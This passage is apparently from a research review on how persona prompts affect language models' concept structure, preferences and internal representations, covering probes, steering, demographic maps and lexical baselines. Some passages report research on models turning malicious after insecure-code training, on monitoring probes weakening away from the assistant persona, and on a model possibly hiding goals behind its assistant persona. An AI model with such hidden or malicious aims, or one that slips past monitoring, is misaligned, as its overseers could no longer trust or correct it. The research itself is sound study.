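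The study supports the claim that GPT-5's broad recommendations are fairly stable across these roles, but it doesn't show that the roles had no effect on them. Stifini and colleagues interpret the lack of a significant difference in accuracy as real convergence, although by their own calculation, 14 of the 15 comparisons had at most a 41% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one observed. They also collected only one answer per role and case, so they can't tell whether repeated answers from the same role would have disagreed almost as often as the different roles did, which was in 28 cases. Answers in the same one of the nine categories could also differ in the details of treatment.

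### Signs that a persona had no effect

Sometimes a model's answers make it obvious that the persona had no effect. In a few of Ogg and colleagues' trials, models replied that they were AI agents and not participants in the study. Experimenters should count such replies separately for each persona before discarding them as invalid.

More often, the model gives valid answers that differ from its answers without the persona by no more than the noise floor. The model may still have responded to the persona. In a test of the city scenes at temperature zero, switching the persona from low to high economic status left 24 of Qwen3-VL's 50 captions unchanged but changed every justification.

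A manipulation check should therefore use the same kind of answer as the main test. If the test collects similarity ratings, the check should include ratings that ought to change with the persona, such as how closely "retirement" relates to "next year" for a 25-year-old and a 64-year-old. Specialist vocabulary would be a poor check for a test of decisions, because GPT-5 used the right vocabulary whether or not its recommendation changed.

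Some apparent effects come from adding any persona, regardless of its content. If a young persona and an old one shift the answers equally in the same direction, the model may only be responding to the extra instruction. A control prompt such as "You are a person taking part in a survey" would help reveal this.

A persona can work and still have only a small effect. The real demographic groups in Song and colleagues' comparison differed by only 0.20 standard deviations on average, so an accurate simulation would also show small differences. Questions on which the real groups differ widely can help distinguish accurate simulation from a weak persona cue.

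## How personas affect internal representations

GPT-5-mini rated the similarity of objects almost identically under 24 names, but ratings can't show how the names affected its activations. Researchers have looked for representations that personas share by training a probe on a model's activations in one role and testing it on activations in another.

### One probe, seven personas

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time, such as a math problem and a request for a story, and recorded which one the model chose to do. From these choices they estimated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the residual stream at the end of the user's message. The prompts contained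 no persona, so the models answered in their default assistant persona, the helpful character a trained chat model shows when it has no other role. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

The researchers then gave Gemma six other personas, chosen from a larger set because their preferences differed. These included a mathematician, a slacker, a contrarian and Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. Kross's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.15, so a probe that only predicted what the assistant would like should have scored about −0.15 on his choices, but the assistant's probe scored 0.24.

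For all 42 combinations of a training persona and a different test persona, the probe's predictions correlated with the test persona's utilities more strongly than the training persona's utilities did. The average correlation for the probe was about 0.44. The activations therefore contain information that tracks what the model currently prefers, whichever of these personas it is playing.

An average of 0.44 is well below 0.87, however, and the predictions were skewed toward the preferences of the persona on which the probe was trained. In the 30 combinations that left out the assistant, they correlated at 0.67 with that persona's preferences and at 0.43 with those of the persona in the prompt. One likely reason is that a probe also learns features of the tasks, such as their topic, that stay the same when the persona changes. With the number of tasks held at 2,000, training on four personas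 instead of one raised the average correlation for a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71.

Two further experiments support the idea that the probe responds to more than topic. Gilg and colleagues had Gemma process ready-made responses to harmful requests and to harmless versions of them. The probe scored the harmless responses higher under the assistant persona and the harmful ones higher under Kross. Scores from a probe trained on a separate text-embedding model, which represents a conversation's content, did not reverse. However, the reversal was clean only in Gemma and only at the end of the response. In the other experiment, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography, for example to say that the person was fascinated by TED talks on AI. The probe ranked the task that matched the changed sentence first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

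Steering gives the strongest evidence that the personas share a representation of preference with the assistant. Adding the assistant's preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other made Gemma choose the first task about 5% or 95% of the time, depending on the direction of steering, averaged over the six personas. The vector could also make Kross, a persona prompted to be disgusted by constructive tasks, choose a helpful task, so it does more than strengthen obedience to the persona.

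Steering with the same methods did not work on Qwen. Trained personas may also share less than prompted ones. When the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist, the assistant's probe predicted the sadist's preferences at −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the assistant's at 0.05. But a similar test on a small Llama model with trained characters found some transfer. Robbani cites this research as showing that personas largely share the mechanisms behind their preferences, but the latest version of the paper claims only that some preference information transfers, which fits the numbers better.

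### Trait vectors under other personas

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, finds that a model's trait vectors differ when they are extracted under different persona prompts. Trait vectors are directions in a model's activations that represent traits such as assertiveness. Researchers normally extract them from the default assistant, then use them to monitor or steer the model. The differences between personas were consistent across traits, and they corresponded to differences in how steering changed behavior and how well probes worked. The paper concludes that probes and steering vectors may become less effective as a model moves away from the assistant persona.

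Gilg and colleagues test whether an existing probe still beats a baseline under a new persona, while the workshop paper measures how much a vector changes when researchers extract it again. The preference probes passed the first test but failed the second. Every probe predicted the other personas' choices to some extent, but the seven vectors, one for each persona, had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09. The assistant's probe also lost much of its accuracy under Kross, the kind of loss the workshop paper warns about.

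The two results also concern different concepts. Any persona that chooses between tasks has to compare them, so a model could reuse one direction for that comparison. Assertiveness takes very different forms in a pirate and a nurse, so it would be less surprising if a model represented it differently for each. Both results are compatible with personas sharing some of their internal mechanisms.

Neither result shows whether the relations among concepts stay the same when the persona changes. A low cosine similarity between two probes is weak evidence that the structure changed, because regressions on thousands of correlated activations can make similar predictions with very different weights. Even if every trait vector moves, the vectors might all rotate together, which would leave the distances between them unchanged. A direct test would compare those distances under each persona.

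### Whether a persona simply adds to a task

If a persona added the same vector to the activations for every task, the distances between tasks would stay the same.

Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested how close models come to such simple addition. The experiment used four prompts for each pair of a persona X and a task Y: one with a bland persona and a standard task, one that changed only the persona, one that changed only the task, and one that changed both. If Δ is the change in activations relative to the first prompt, the part that addition fails to explain is

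$$\text{Inter}=\Delta_{XY}-\Delta_X-\Delta_Y$$

The first set of personas consisted of Warren Buffett, Karl Marx, Yoda and Maya Angelou, who performed tasks such as writing a haiku about Monday mornings. A second set described eight professions in more detail. The three models were small, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

At the last token of the prompt in layer 14 of the Gemma model, the combined effect of a famous persona and a task had a typical cosine similarity of 0.87 with the sum of their separate effects. This corresponds to an angle of 29 degrees, so the difference between the combined effect and the sum must be at least about half as long as the combined effect. A difference of that size could easily change which tasks lie close together.

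Xu also replaced the real activations with the sum and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The median was 0.0004 at layer 6, 0.033 at layer 10, 0.37 at layer 14 and 1.37 at layer 18. Errors were also small at the first two tokens of the answer. Xu concludes that the effects of persona and task are nearly additive in early and middle layers around the start of the answer.

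The small errors are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model can still access the persona's description in the prompt through attention. Xu checked whether the answers contained words typical of the persona, such as "symptom" for a doctor. They did in 16 of 24 cases with the real activations and in 14 with the sum in their place. But they also did in 15 cases when Xu subtracted the persona's contribution at that position, compared with one case when the prompt had no persona.

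In another test, Xu removed the persona from the prompt and inserted the exact activations from the run with the persona. This closed only 13% of the gap between the two sets of outputs, and using the sum closed 7%. A persona therefore acts through many positions in the prompt, and comparing activations at a single position may miss most of its effect.

### The default assistant among other roles

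Tests of personas usually use a prompt without a persona as the baseline. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) show in *The Assistant Axis* why this baseline is not neutral. They had three models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 roles, including consultant, ghost, teenager and bard. For each role, they combined five prompts with 240 questions that characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. They averaged the residual stream in a middle layer over the responses that fitted each role, then applied principal component analysis to the averages.

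The first component ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The arrangement of roles along it was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant lay 3% of the way in from the most extreme role on this component, compared with 27% to 50% on the next nine. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to the default assistant.

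Steering the models away from the assistant end of the axis made them more likely to take on another identity. Qwen, for example, generated text describing itself as an economist born in São Paulo. Much of the arrangement seems to predate assistant training, because the version of Gemma trained only to predict text showed nearly the same components when it processed the chat model's responses.

Because the default assistant is at one extreme, almost any persona will move the activations in the same direction. A young persona and an old one could each differ a lot from the default but little from each other. This could also explain why opposite personas seemed to shift value profiles in the same direction in Song and colleagues' experiment, though nobody has measured the two effects together. Experimenters should compare personas with one another as well as with the default.

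*Social Priors* (2026) points out that distance along the axis does not identify the persona. Lu and colleagues found that the angel and demon personas lay about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A model can also move along the axis without a persona prompt. Conversations about coding kept the models near the assistant end, while discussions of emotional problems or AI consciousness moved them away. Changing the task can therefore partly change the persona.

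All the personas so far have been characters with vivid habits, aims or professions. A label such as "a 70-year-old woman" gives much less information about how someone talks and what they want, so its effect may be weaker and of a different kind. A probe that works for both the assistant and Damien Kross may still fail to distinguish two demographic groups.

### A map of demographic groups

Robbani tested demographic groups directly by comparing activations with answers to Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Each of the 169 groups combined two attributes, such as Asian and Hindu, or aged 18–29 and Democrat, and the groups covered six pairings of attribute types. For each pair of groups, Robbani averaged the distance between their answers over up to 300 questions, using the same distance measure that underlies Santurkar and colleagues' score.

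The main model was the base version of Mistral-7B. Robbani gave it short descriptions of a survey respondent in four wordings and recorded activations at the last token in 1,089 places: 33 points along the residual stream, the 32 blocks that transform the output of attention, and 1,024 attention heads. Robbani then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the arrangement of the groups at each place with the surveys.

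Much of the structure was hard to detect in the residual stream. For groups defined by religion and party, the residual stream's best correlation with the surveys was 0.26, compared with 0.60 for the best attention head. One head in layer 11 correlated significantly with the surveys for all six combinations of attributes.

The second column of the table gives the best heads' correlations, corrected for the search, as a range from two methods. The third and fourth columns are for the head in layer 11, first when the prompt only described the respondent and then when it also asked an opinion question. The last column shows how much the model's answers changed when the whole identity changed, as a share of their total error.

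| Groups defined by | Best heads, corrected | Layer 11 head, description only | Same head, with a question | Effect of changing identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 2.6% |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 1.0% |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 1.6% |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 3.6% |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
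| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 1.2% |

The map is good for some attributes and poor for others. It was worst for race and religion, where the result depended heavily on wording. At the best head, the correlation was 0.16 with one description and 0.45 with another. Once Robbani removed the effect of similarity between the words themselves, the correlation at the layer 11 head was no longer significant for these groups. A test that works for age or party may therefore not work for race.

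Adding a question after the persona description weakened the map for five of the six combinations, most of all for education and income. The task therefore affected the representations even in an experiment about personas. Someone who recorded activations after the persona description alone would overestimate how much of the map remains when the model answers.

Robbani repeated the mapping on Qwen3-8B and two versions of it that other researchers had trained to simulate people. Attention heads again did better than the residual stream, and the combination of race and religion was again the weakest. The extra training hardly changed the map.

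The items in this map are the demographic groups themselves. The study shows that the model's internal representations of demographic descriptions differ in an orderly way, which is a precondition for orderly changes in other concepts but not evidence of them. Robbani did not examine whether a model answering as a Hindu respondent arranges animals, tools or values differently from one answering as a Mormon respondent.

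### From the map to the answer

Robbani next checked whether these differences appear in the model's answers. When the prompt named a different group, the predicted answers moved toward that group's real answers by about 0.004, which is under 2% of their average error of 0.37. The shift was 3.2% of the error on another set of questions, and 3.9% for a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions.

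The error is a demanding standard of comparison, because much of it has nothing to do with the group. But in Robbani's one example, changing the persona also had a small effect compared with the real difference between the groups. On a question where people aged 18–29 and 50–64 differed by 11 points, it moved the model's answer by 1.7 points. These figures come from the probabilities of the answer letters, so a persona might have more effect on free text.

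Robbani used activation patching to find where identity enters the computation. Each prompt first gave the respondent's identity as the answer to a multiple-choice question, then asked for an opinion. Robbani copied the outputs of all 32 attention heads in one layer, at the identity answer, from a prompt about one group to the same place in a prompt about another. If that layer carries identity information that affects the answer, the prediction should move toward the first group's real opinions. For each combination of attributes, Robbani tested 12 pairs of groups and chose 20 questions per pair on which the two groups disagreed strongly.

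Robbani chose layer 11 in advance, based on the map. Patching there had a clear effect only for race and ideology (p = 0.002), where it produced 42% of the movement caused by a complete change of identity. Yet race and ideology had one of the poorer maps. Education and income had one of the best, but patching had no clear effect for them at any layer, and the most promising layer had a corrected p-value of 0.82. The result for age and party was suggestive but not significant after correction.

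One layer 11 head matched the surveys for every combination, but when Robbani patched it alone, it never produced a significant shift in the right direction. For race and religion, it did worse than a randomly chosen head in all 12 pairs. Someone who wanted to steer a model toward a group's opinions might well have chosen this head because it matched the surveys.

Robbani concludes that information about groups can be readable, faithfully arranged and used, and that each property needs its own test. If a model gave every group an arbitrary vector, a probe trained on all the groups could recover each one's opinions, but the distances between the vectors would not reflect how the groups differ. The distances could also be right while later layers use only the question. A probe tests whether the information is readable, RSA tests whether it is faithfully arranged, and only an intervention such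 as patching tests whether it is used.

The causal findings rest on one model, Mistral-7B, and on patching mostly one layer at a time, which can miss information that many layers carry at once. Copying layers 11 and 18 together made little difference for age and party, but Robbani did not try this for education and income, where it matters most. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) shows that demographic information can affect a model's decisions without being confined to one place. Its steering experiments showed that information about race affected credit decisions, although a search for individual features that responded to race found none. Race in that study described a loan applicant, not the model's persona, so the result doesn't contradict Robbani's.

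### Reading a group's opinions

*What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, 2026) used models' activations to estimate how 22 demographic groups would answer opinion questions. These estimates matched people's answers 52% to 66% better than the models' own answers did. Information about the groups' opinions appeared quickly in the middle layers, and the paper traced its loss to the final conversion into token probabilities.

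Robbani's probe also beat the model's answers, by 21% to 31% for the layer 11 head. But a much simpler method, which ignored the respondent's group and predicted the average real answer of the other groups to the same question, beat the probe. For age and party, its average error was 0.133, compared with 0.211 for the probe. Robbani also ranked the groups on each question separately, and the rankings from the probes and from the model's answers both had almost no correlation with the real ones.

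Robbani's probe thus mostly recovered how people in general answer a question, and little about how groups differ. Some of the improvement that Jahanparast and colleagues report may also come from predicting these general answers. The overall map can still be faithful, because it averages over hundreds of questions and small differences add up.

Jahanparast and colleagues also found features in attention heads that respond to particular groups, and changing these features moved a model's answers closer to a group's opinions or further away. This finding is compatible with the weak effects in Mistral. Steering the features shows that group information can affect an answer when the intervention is strong enough, while changing the identity in the prompt shows how much it affects answers in ordinary use.

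### Which layers separate personas

Experimenters have to decide which layers to record, and the evidence does not point to a single depth. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, looked for the layers that best separate 14 personas defined by political views, ethical theories and personality traits. None of the personas was demographic. They gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters statements that a person of the given kind would or would not make, such as "I am quiet and don't socialize much" for an introvert, and recorded the models' internal representations of each statement's last token. They did not use persona prompts.

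In all three models, the two sets of statements were furthest apart in the final third of the layers. In the last layer of Llama 3, political views had more distinct patterns than ethical theories. The five ethical personas shared 17.6% of the activation vector positions that helped identify them, while the four political personas shared 9.4%.

Measuring distance makes the two sets of statements seem to separate later in the network than they do. For agreeableness in Llama 3, the distance between the sets rose from 0.4 in an early layer to 27.6 in the last one, but vectors in the residual stream generally grow longer with depth, which increases the distances between them. The silhouette score, which compares the gap between two clusters with the spread inside them, rose only from 0.50 to 0.79. The sets were therefore already fairly distinct in the early layer, perhaps because the statements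 used different words.

Other measures point to the middle of the model. Jahanparast and colleagues found that knowledge of group opinions emerged there. For five of Robbani's six combinations, the average attention head matched the surveys best in the middle half of Mistral. In Gemma, the preference vector controlled choices best at layer 23, although its predictions were best at layer 32. The layer where two personas are furthest apart may therefore be the wrong one for testing whether they arrange concepts differently, or for changing the model's behavior.

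## Deciding whether a stable structure belongs to the model

Suppose a model arranges animals and tools the same way across several rewordings, a change of task and a dozen personas. Researchers who call this arrangement a genuine property of the model could be making any of three claims, which need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that anyone who questions the model in a reasonable way will find the same structure. The model's answers alone can establish this if the experimenters measured the noise, set a margin in advance and varied the prompts widely. The claim extends only to the kinds of prompt they tried.

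A stronger claim is that the model's weights encode the structure and that the model uses it to produce answers. Recurrence doesn't establish this, because a model could recall each rating separately from a published study without arranging the concepts that way in any layer. Experimenters have to find the structure in the activations and then intervene on it. If the model uses the structure, moving the vector for "wolf" toward "saw" should make it rate the two as more alike and pick "saw" as the odd one out less often. The intervention is necessary because a structure can match human data without affecting the model's answers. Robbani's map of groups by education and income matched the surveys well, but swapping one group's identity for another's inside the model had no clear effect on its answers.

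The strongest claim is that the structure is the view of a unified agent, one whose beliefs or preferences are consistent and guide its behavior. Similarity ratings provide little support for this claim, since a library catalogue also has a stable arrangement without having beliefs or preferences. The relevant evidence would be a preference order that persists through a conversation, fits the model's other stated aims and affects behavior that nobody asked about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested for one such effect, better writing for preferred outcomes, and did not find it.

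### Why a structure might look stable

The simplest explanation for a stable result is that the persona prompt had no effect, which a manipulation check should reveal. When the structure is measured in the model's activations, the check has to use the same tokens as the main measurement. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ran Qwen 3 32B through a conversation that gradually leads the model to describe itself as conscious. They tracked its position on Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis. In a second run, they held the model near the assistant end of the axis while it wrote its replies. The model's positions in the two runs differed clearly during its replies but were almost identical while it processed the user's messages. The experiment was small and covered one direction in one conversation. Still, if experimenters put the concept words in the user's messages and record activations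 there, they could find a stable structure simply because the role is barely active at those tokens.

Another possibility is that the structure belongs to the language of the test. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) proposed this for human questionnaires in *Predicting Survey Responses*, calling it the semantic theory of survey response. They argue that the meanings of the items largely determine how the answers correlate, before anyone fills in the questionnaire. For example, someone who agrees that today is Monday will also agree that tomorrow is Tuesday, and someone who likes working somewhere will probably deny wanting to quit.

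Arnulf and colleagues tested the theory with two kinds of text-analysis program that estimate how similar two sentences are in meaning. The estimates explained 79% of the variance in the correlations between items on a leadership questionnaire answered by 1,649 employees of a financial company. In two other workplace samples, they explained 53% and 47%. The employees in the first sample read a Norwegian translation, while the programs worked from English texts, so shared spellings can't account for the match.

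However, the 79% figure partly reflects a decision by the researchers. The programs couldn't tell an assertion from its denial, so Arnulf and colleagues used leadership theory to decide which pairs of items should correlate negatively. They identified 255 of the 264 negative pairs correctly, which probably improved the fit a good deal.

The theory failed for one questionnaire, a 60-item personality test taken by 5,332 students, where similarity of meaning explained only 0.4% of the variance. Arnulf and colleagues had expected a poor fit, because designers of such tests avoid items that restate one another. A structure that stays the same across personas would therefore be harder to attribute to wording on the personality test than on the leadership questionnaire, where it would be weak evidence about a model.

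*Culture Blind Leadership Research* emphasizes that the theory concerns relations between items, not the level of the scores. A persona could therefore greatly raise a model's job satisfaction scores without changing the correlations, which are determined by the wording of the items. The same paper warns that questionnaires of this kind may fail to detect cultural differences between real people. If so, finding the same correlations under a Norwegian and a Chinese persona would reveal little about the model, because the questionnaire might give the same result with Norwegian and Chinese people.

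The check is a lexical baseline, which experimenters should compute with a current embedding model instead of relying on the 2014 figures. In *Measuring How LLMs Internalize Human Psychological Concepts*, Hamada, Fujisawa and colleagues (2025) had several models judge the similarity of items in 43 questionnaires, then grouped the items by similarity. The best GPT-4 version put 66% of the items in the category the questionnaire's designers intended, compared with 32% by chance. A plain embedding model reached 64%, which was not significantly different. On this task, then, GPT-4 could produce a stable grouping from little more than the similarity of the sentences.

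A baseline can also remove too much. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) separates the words of a questionnaire from their meaning. Similarity based on the words alone reproduced 82.9% of the contrast between the questionnaire's groups of items, but 83.7% of the contrast remained when the items were paraphrased. The two shares overlap heavily, so no correction can divide the structure neatly into wording and meaning. The better an embedding captures meaning, the more of the concept structure is removed when its similarities are subtracted. A structure that disappears after such a correction may still be real, because the result shows only that the model added nothing detectable to what the embedding already contained.

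Predicting individual answers allows a fairer comparison between a model and a baseline. In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) gave three recent models some of each person's survey answers and had them predict the rest. The baseline chose the answer closest in meaning to one the person had already given. The study used public data from a survey about automated cars and non-public data from one about light electric vehicles.

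When the models saw only a fifth of the answers, they beat the baseline on the public survey but not on the unpublished one. The relations among items showed the same pattern. The table gives the similarity between the real covariance matrix and the one from the completed data, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Survey, with 20% of answers known | Three language models | Two baselines |
|---|---|---|
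| Automated cars (public data) | 0.91–0.94 | 0.71–0.74 |
| Light electric vehicles (unpublished data) | 0.87–0.91 | 0.91–0.95 |

Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl suggest that the models may have seen the public data, or similar studies, in training. The two surveys cover different topics, so other explanations remain possible. The models did better with more information, and Gemini 3.7 Flash beat the baseline on the unpublished survey once it had half the answers. But the experiment shows that a structure that looks like understanding on a well-known questionnaire can reflect only sentence similarity on an unfamiliar one.

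### Familiar tests and habits of answering

Song and colleagues found that models usually recognize what a questionnaire measures, and a model that does can answer consistently under any persona. Another version of their study, *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), reports that larger models were better at recognizing established items but no better at recognizing the realistic replies. Larger models could therefore give more stable answers on a published questionnaire without having firmer values.

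Experimenters can test whether the structure is stable because the model recognizes the test by writing new items, which the model can't recall from the published version. But a new item such as "I make friends easily" is still obviously a measure of sociability, so the set should also include situations in which the trait matters but the wording doesn't name it. If the structure holds for both kinds of item, recognition is an unlikely explanation.

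A general habit of answering can also create stable relations between questionnaires. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 language models without a persona. A single component explained 47.1% of the variance in the models' questionnaire scores, although the questionnaires covered topics as varied as empathy, mindfulness, personality and cognitive style. The component partly reflected how readily a model claimed to have feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how socially desirable its answers were. Ratings of the items on these two properties and four others explained only 22% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the component.

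This matters for persona tests because a human persona lets the model claim feelings. Plisiecki and colleagues also told the models to answer as a typical human. This reduced disagreement between models on some items, and a score built from those items correlated with the component at 0.86. A simulated 20-year-old and a simulated 70-year-old might therefore resemble each other, and differ from the default assistant, mainly because both can report feeling dizzy. Comparing each of them with a "typical human" persona would separate this effect from the effect of age.

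Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found a related pattern in their simulated employees. On all four questionnaires, a single general factor explained a larger share of the common variance in the models' answers than in people's, by 0.08 to 0.12. A strong general factor makes correlation matrices look alike even if the finer relations between traits differ.

### When broad categories carry the match

The division into animals and tools can make concept structure look stable across personas even when the rest of the structure changes completely. Suppose this division accounts for 70% of the variance in the distances under each of two personas, and the remaining variation under one is unrelated to that under the other. The two distance matrices will still correlate at 0.70. If both have a reliability of 0.90, that correlation is 78% of the ceiling, which looks fairly stable.

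A within-category analysis, with its own reliability ceiling, would give a correlation near zero in this case. For concepts without clear categories, experimenters can compare each concept's nearest neighbors. Hollowell did this for 171 emotions across the layers of a Gemma model. The similarities between emotions in the first twelve layers closely matched those in a later layer, with an average agreement of 0.89. But only three or four of a typical emotion's five nearest neighbors were the same in the later layer, a considerable local change that the overall match doesn't show.

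### Structure that comes from text

The same emotion study raises a harder question about the lexical baseline. Hollowell studied a base version of Gemma, while Sofroniew and colleagues studied Claude, a trained assistant from another company. Yet the main direction of variation among the emotions explained 26.7% of the variance in Gemma and about 27% in Claude, and it correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.72 in Gemma and 0.81 in Claude.

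Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, extended the comparison to six Gemma 2 models, a base version and an assistant version at each of three sizes. A rotation and a uniform resizing, fitted to four-fifths of the emotions, were usually enough to locate the rest in another model. Across all 15 pairs of models, only one emotion in one pair did not land nearest its counterpart. After assistant training, the measures at the main layer stayed within the margins Hollowell had set in advance.

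Part of this agreement comes from the stories used to extract the emotions, all of which Claude wrote in English. Hollowell also matched emotions between two sets of stories on different topics. Matching by word counts was about 88% accurate, the same as matching by the models' activations. Stories about fear use similar words whatever the topic, so success at this matching task is weak evidence for a shared way of representing fear.

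A structure can come from English and still belong to a model. Whether a particular model encodes and uses a structure is a separate question from where the structure came from and how many others share it. A person who groups fear with panic learned to do so partly from other people, but we still consider the grouping that person's own. The context-free vectors that Gemma looks up for its input tokens are part of its weights, so a structure already present in them is encoded in the model.

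The baseline still helps to show what the rest of the network adds. In the six Gemma models, vectors built only from the context-free vectors correlated with pleasantness ratings at 0.48 to 0.51, compared with 0.71 to 0.78 at the main layer. For arousal, the baseline correlations were 0.12 to 0.18, none of them significant, compared with 0.36 to 0.67 at the main layer.

A model can encode a structure without using it. Hollowell's evidence on Gemma is purely observational, while Sofroniew and colleagues changed Claude's behavior by steering along its emotion vectors. The case that the structure is both encoded and used is therefore stronger for Claude than for Gemma.

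When different models share a structure, that counts against the claim that it expresses one agent's view. If a base model, its assistant version and a competitor's assistant all place fear next to panic, that arrangement can't show what is distinctive about any of them. Two novelists can disagree about politics and religion and still agree that fear is more like panic than like pride.

### Why a structure might look unstable

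When a structure appears to change, the first thing to rule out is noise. Hollowell estimated it by repeatedly resampling the stories for a single model and rebuilding all the emotion vectors. In 95% of cases, two such versions of one model agreed at 0.9976 or higher. Different Gemma models agreed at 0.992 to 0.996, so the differences between them were real but tiny.

A poor read-out can also make a stable structure seem to appear or disappear. Hollowell had decided to measure each model two-thirds of the way through its layers, which gave layer 17.33 in the smallest model, rounded to 17. In that model's base version, the second main direction correlated with ratings of excitement at 0.50 in layer 17 and 0.66 in layer 18. Using layer 17 made the correlation appear to rise by 0.17 from the smallest model to the largest, but using layer 18 would have made the rise 0.01. A persona that moves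 a computation one layer later could similarly make a stable structure seem to change, so experimenters should compare several neighboring layers.

The choice of which token to measure also matters. Hollowell took the documents that most activated each emotion vector and located the token where the activation was strongest. The emotion's name appeared in 148 of these documents, but activation peaked on it in only nine. The peak was often on punctuation, numerals or function words in an emotional passage. Measuring only at the concept word may therefore miss activity at other tokens.

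The response format can also distort the concept structure elicited from a model. GPT-3, for example, had trouble with a seven-point scale. The remedy is to collect the same judgments in another format before concluding that the concepts changed.

If the change is real, it may still be a sensible response to the context. People's judgments depend on context too, as in the case of the pear and the lightbulb. A person who normally groups dogs with wolves will separate them when asked which animals a toddler could play with. A model that kept them together for that question would give a worse answer, so its stability would not be a strength.

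To identify sensible adaptation, experimenters should write down which relations the new context ought to change and in which direction. They should also check that the original structure returns when they remove the context, and collect judgments from people in the same situation. Trhlik and colleagues found that country rankings depended on the writing task, but this result is hard to judge without human judgments for comparison, because a human writer might also recommend different countries in a vlog and a news article.

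### Whose structure it would be

These checks can show that a structure recurs and that the model uses it, but not whether it belongs to the model as a whole, to a character the model is playing, or to no agent at all. Researchers disagree about this partly because they disagree about what a language model is.

Role-play and simulator accounts treat the model as an engine that can produce many characters. Beckmann and Butlin trace the idea to "Simulators", an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, and to work by Murray Shanahan and colleagues. On these accounts, preferences that change with the persona belong to the characters, who may be too short-lived to count as individuals. A structure common to all the characters belongs to the engine, much as an author uses one vocabulary to write very different characters, but this doesn't imply that the engine has preferences.

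In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that learning to predict text teaches a model to simulate many personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Their evidence includes experiments in which training a model to write insecure code made it express malicious wishes on unrelated topics. The same code had no such effect when the training prompts asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues attribute the difference to what the examples imply about the character, since writing flawed code on request is obedient, but inserting it unasked suggests bad intentions.

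They also cite evidence that models represent the Assistant's traits with the same internal features they use for people in fiction and other text. If so, many relations between concepts should stay the same when the persona changes, because all the personas use those features. Preferences and beliefs could change more. This would fit the findings that names barely affect the similarity of objects and that Damien Kross, the cruel persona, likes different tasks from the assistant.

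Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behavior the Assistant explains. One extreme is what researchers call the shoggoth view, after a fictional monster, in which the model is an alien agent wearing the Assistant as a mask. The other is the operating system view, in which the model runs the Assistant as a neutral simulation and has no goals of its own. Between them, the model might have a simple mechanism that switches personas to serve a goal, such as keeping users engaged, even though no single persona has that goal.

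One of their experiments tests for a preference outside the Assistant's own replies. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide whether Claude got a task it liked or one it disliked. In one example, the model gave a probability of 88% to the outcome that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. The effect appeared across 50 versions of the prompt, while the base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

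This stable preference appears in an unusual place, and it is evidence against the idea that an assistant model still only predicts text. Yet each account can explain it. The underlying model might share the Assistant's preferences, or it might have learned to write stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer. The Assistant's traits might also affect everything the model writes. A result that persists when the persona is removed can therefore strengthen the evidence that a preference exists without showing whose preference it is.

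### Candidates for a mind

Beckmann and Butlin ask what would have the mental states if a language model has any, and find three candidates most plausible:

- The model as it runs through a single conversation, whatever role it plays there.
- The part of a conversation in which one persona is active.
- The machinery in a model that produces a given persona, wherever that persona appears.

Stability tests provide evidence about these candidates but can't settle which is correct. If preferences persist when the persona changes within a conversation, that supports the first candidate, and if they change with the persona, that supports the other two. The third also requires the same preferences to return when the same persona appears in a new conversation. Experimenters can test this by inducing the persona repeatedly from different starting points.

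The model carries information forward through a conversation, which gives the first candidate an advantage that comparing answers can't reveal. In a second experiment, Beckmann and Butlin shifted the stored activations from Qwen's earlier replies toward the assistant and left the text unchanged. Before the change, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten answers to "who are you?", and afterward it called itself a language model in all ten. The persona thus persisted partly through the stored activations, and a new persona in the same conversation may inherit much from the old one.

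Beckmann and Butlin also distinguish roles from personas, which limits what demographic prompts can show. They define a persona as a stable set of dispositions that affects behavior across many subjects, such as the helpful assistant or the malicious character that appears after training on insecure code. A role can be a thin layer on top of a persona. They cite a study in which convincing historical roles left a model's representations of truth largely intact, while training that made the model broadly malicious changed them more. An instruction to answer as a 70-year-old woman probably creates a role, so a structure that survives it could still break down under a change of persona.

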